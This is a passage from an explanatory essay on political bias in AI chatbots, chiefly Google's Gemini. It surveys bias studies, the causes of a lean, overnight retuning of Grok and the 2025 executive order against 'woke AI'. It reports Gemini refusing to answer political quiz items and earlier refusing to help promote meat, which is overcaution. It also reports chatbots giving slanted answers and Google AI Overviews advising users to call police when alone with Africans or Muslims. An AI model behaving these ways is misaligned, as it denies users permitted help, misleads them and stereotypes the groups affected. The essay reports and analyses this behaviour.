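Next, Rozado asked the models for policy recommendations on 27 subjects, 30 times each, and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, label them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. GPT-4o mini also rated the tone of what the chatbots wrote about 290 public figures. The chatbots leaned left on both measures. The weak point is the use of GPT-4o mini as the rater, since Rozado's own ranking puts the larger GPT-4o among the most left-leaning chatbots. Finally, he gave every model three political quizzes, ten times each. The chatbots scored left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre.

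Rozado combined the four measures by converting each into standard scores, which show how far a model is from the group average, and taking their mean. The combined score ranks the models against one another but has no neutral point. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most left-leaning of the 20 chatbots. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, the month of the pictures, so the result suited the company's critics.

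But the least left-leaning chatbot was also Google's, a small open model called Gemma 1.1 2b. A larger Gemma came sixteenth. That spread is odd if a company's beliefs determine how its chatbots lean. It may be partly an artefact, because Rozado warns that incoherent text can hide a lean in base models, and the same could be true of a very small chatbot.

### Gemini in the tests of 2025 and 2026

Four months later, a Stanford-led study by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer nearly reversed the result for Google. It used people as judges instead of software. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The raters compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model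 Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, which had the weakest. On average, their ratings of Google's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Raters saw the second-strongest left slant in models from xAI, the company of Elon Musk, who had called Gemini "woke". They also saw a left lean in an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither company is likely to promote American progressive politics, so a model's lean is a poor guide to its owner's beliefs.

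Hall acknowledges that how partisan an answer looks doesn't show whether it is correct. The death penalty is a fairly safe subject for this method because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

In late 2025, researchers at the think tank Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and a prompt from Rozado's earlier work, and reported the results in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* When a chatbot declined to choose an answer, the researchers insisted up to five times, and most chatbots eventually chose one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and Gemini did so consistently, replying that as an AI it had no political beliefs or preferences. In February 2024, Gemini had been willing to compare Musk's influence with Hitler's. Its later refusals suggest that Google had tuned it to stay out of politics, but they don't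 prove that it has no lean.

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested whether chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political matters (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). The six chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, which comes from the conservative social network Gab (Vivek, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*). ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time, according to Wulfsohn's *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (2026). Gemini "overwhelmingly" offered both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). An answer that presents both sides can still give one of them better arguments, but this result is very different from Gemini's earlier refusal to help promote meat.

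Rozado and Hall's team disagree about xAI as well as Google, since Rozado ranked xAI's chatbot, Grok, second least left-leaning. Differences in their prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Rozado asked how the United States could refine its policies on a subject, which may lead chatbots to propose that the government do more. Hall's team asked about open disputes such as school vouchers, where a chatbot can answer cautiously by setting out both positions. The model versions may have differed too. None of these studies ran the same test on the February 2024 Gemini and its successors, so they cannot measure how much Google changed it.

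Still, the later tests found Gemini unusually reluctant to take sides, which is more consistent with a fault that was fixed than with a lasting political lean. Google's critics could argue that the company has only learned to hide its employees' opinions, but even then, users would no longer be getting slanted answers.

### Where a lean comes from

A chatbot can pick up a political lean from its training text, from the people who rate its answers, or from standing instructions. Only the last two are part of tuning.

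Brookings points to Wikipedia and Reddit, a discussion site whose users lean left, as training text that could help explain the lean. Rozado adds journalism and academic papers, but doubts that these and Wikipedia make up enough of the training text to explain it. He leaves the question open, partly because the leading companies do not disclose what they train on.

Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, scored left of centre on both quizzes, a lean its owner presumably did not want. It did so even though its answers cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning. The chatbot relies on another company's AI search service, Perplexity, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had tuned it to be conservative.

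After the main training, a company asks people to rate a model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Rozado notes that these raters may follow the norms around them or guess what their employer wants, and so add a lean that no manager ordered. The chatbots in his report leaned further left than the base models, which points to tuning as a cause. But the base models' answers were incoherent, which could have hidden a lean that was already there. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) examined seven models, including a version of Gemini, and also describe the causes of the common liberal orientation as unclear.

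Companies can quickly change a chatbot's political lean. Hall's team found that telling many models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. In July 2025 a Grok response gave "misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version gave low birth rates instead. This was a clear case of ideological tuning, but it worked only partly. Brookings found that Grok had moved right on one of two quizzes but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

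Google's critics can fairly argue that a company that could reduce a chatbot's political lean with a sentence, and doesn't, has chosen to leave it in place. But this is an argument about neglect, and it is stronger against OpenAI than against Google.

### An error in the opposite direction

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, gave alarming advice to people who said they were alone with a member of certain groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door and call emergency services. It added that being alone with someone is only a concern if you feel threatened, then returned to suggestions such as leaving the area. A search about being alone with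 an Indian produced similar advice.

Google's AI Overview gave the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra a harmful answer to the query "am alone with a muslim", but not when he used "christian" or "hindu" instead. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026), he cautions that other users had reported such answers for other religions and identities, and that results probably vary with place, time and user. The story then spread in France, where Imperatrice repeated the experiment with several models and nationalities in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* ("I am with an Algerian", 2026). Euronews covered it in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). *Google corrige busca com IA* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Google corrected the answers within days.

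A company that built one protective attitude towards minorities into all its products would not have released this, and it is hard to believe that anyone at Google wanted it. The model may have learned from its training text to associate some groups with danger, and a general rule about taking possible emergencies seriously may then have produced this result. If that guess is right, the fault resembles the one in 2024, when a well-meant rule was also applied where it did not belong.

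The finding most weakens the critics' argument that Google's staff let the images of black popes through out of approval or fear. Fear cannot explain the advice about Africans, because any employee could have safely objected to it. Google can evidently miss an embarrassing fault even when its staff are free to point it out. The comparison is imperfect, since a Viking is an obvious test for an image generator, while few testers would think to type "I'm alone with an African". The answers also came from a different product two and a half years later, so they cannot settle the reason for the 2024 instruction.

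### The order against "woke AI"

By then the federal government had adopted the ideological reading of the pictures as policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings"; the example does not mention the German soldiers. The order does not name Google, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies Gemini and Meta's image tool Imagine as the models behind its 2024 examples.

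The order also says this happened because the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", but offers no evidence. It therefore shows how influential the critics' account became, but doesn't strengthen the case for it.

Federal agencies may now buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

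Because the neutrality rule includes the word "intentionally," a lean that a model absorbed from its training text would not break it. A vendor can also meet the rule's openness requirement by disclosing its standing instructions, so a company could arguably keep a diversity instruction like Gemini's if it published the wording and the answers stayed historically accurate. The order covers models that generate language, and it left the White House budget office to say when agencies should consider applying the principles to other kinds. The principles therefore do not automatically apply to image generators, although the order's first example came from one.

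The budget office had 120 days to issue guidance but took three weeks longer, sending *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) to agencies on 11 December. Vendors seeking contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies.

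Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Hall had complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. Without a set measure, a vendor that evaluates itself could choose a flattering test, since Hall's study and Rozado's put Google near opposite ends of the scale.

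The policy was still in force in late 2026. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo stating that compliance was mandatory and providing template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Pentagon departments can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. They must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, although, according to an attachment to the memo, contractors further removed from the model's developer will generally have less information to provide.
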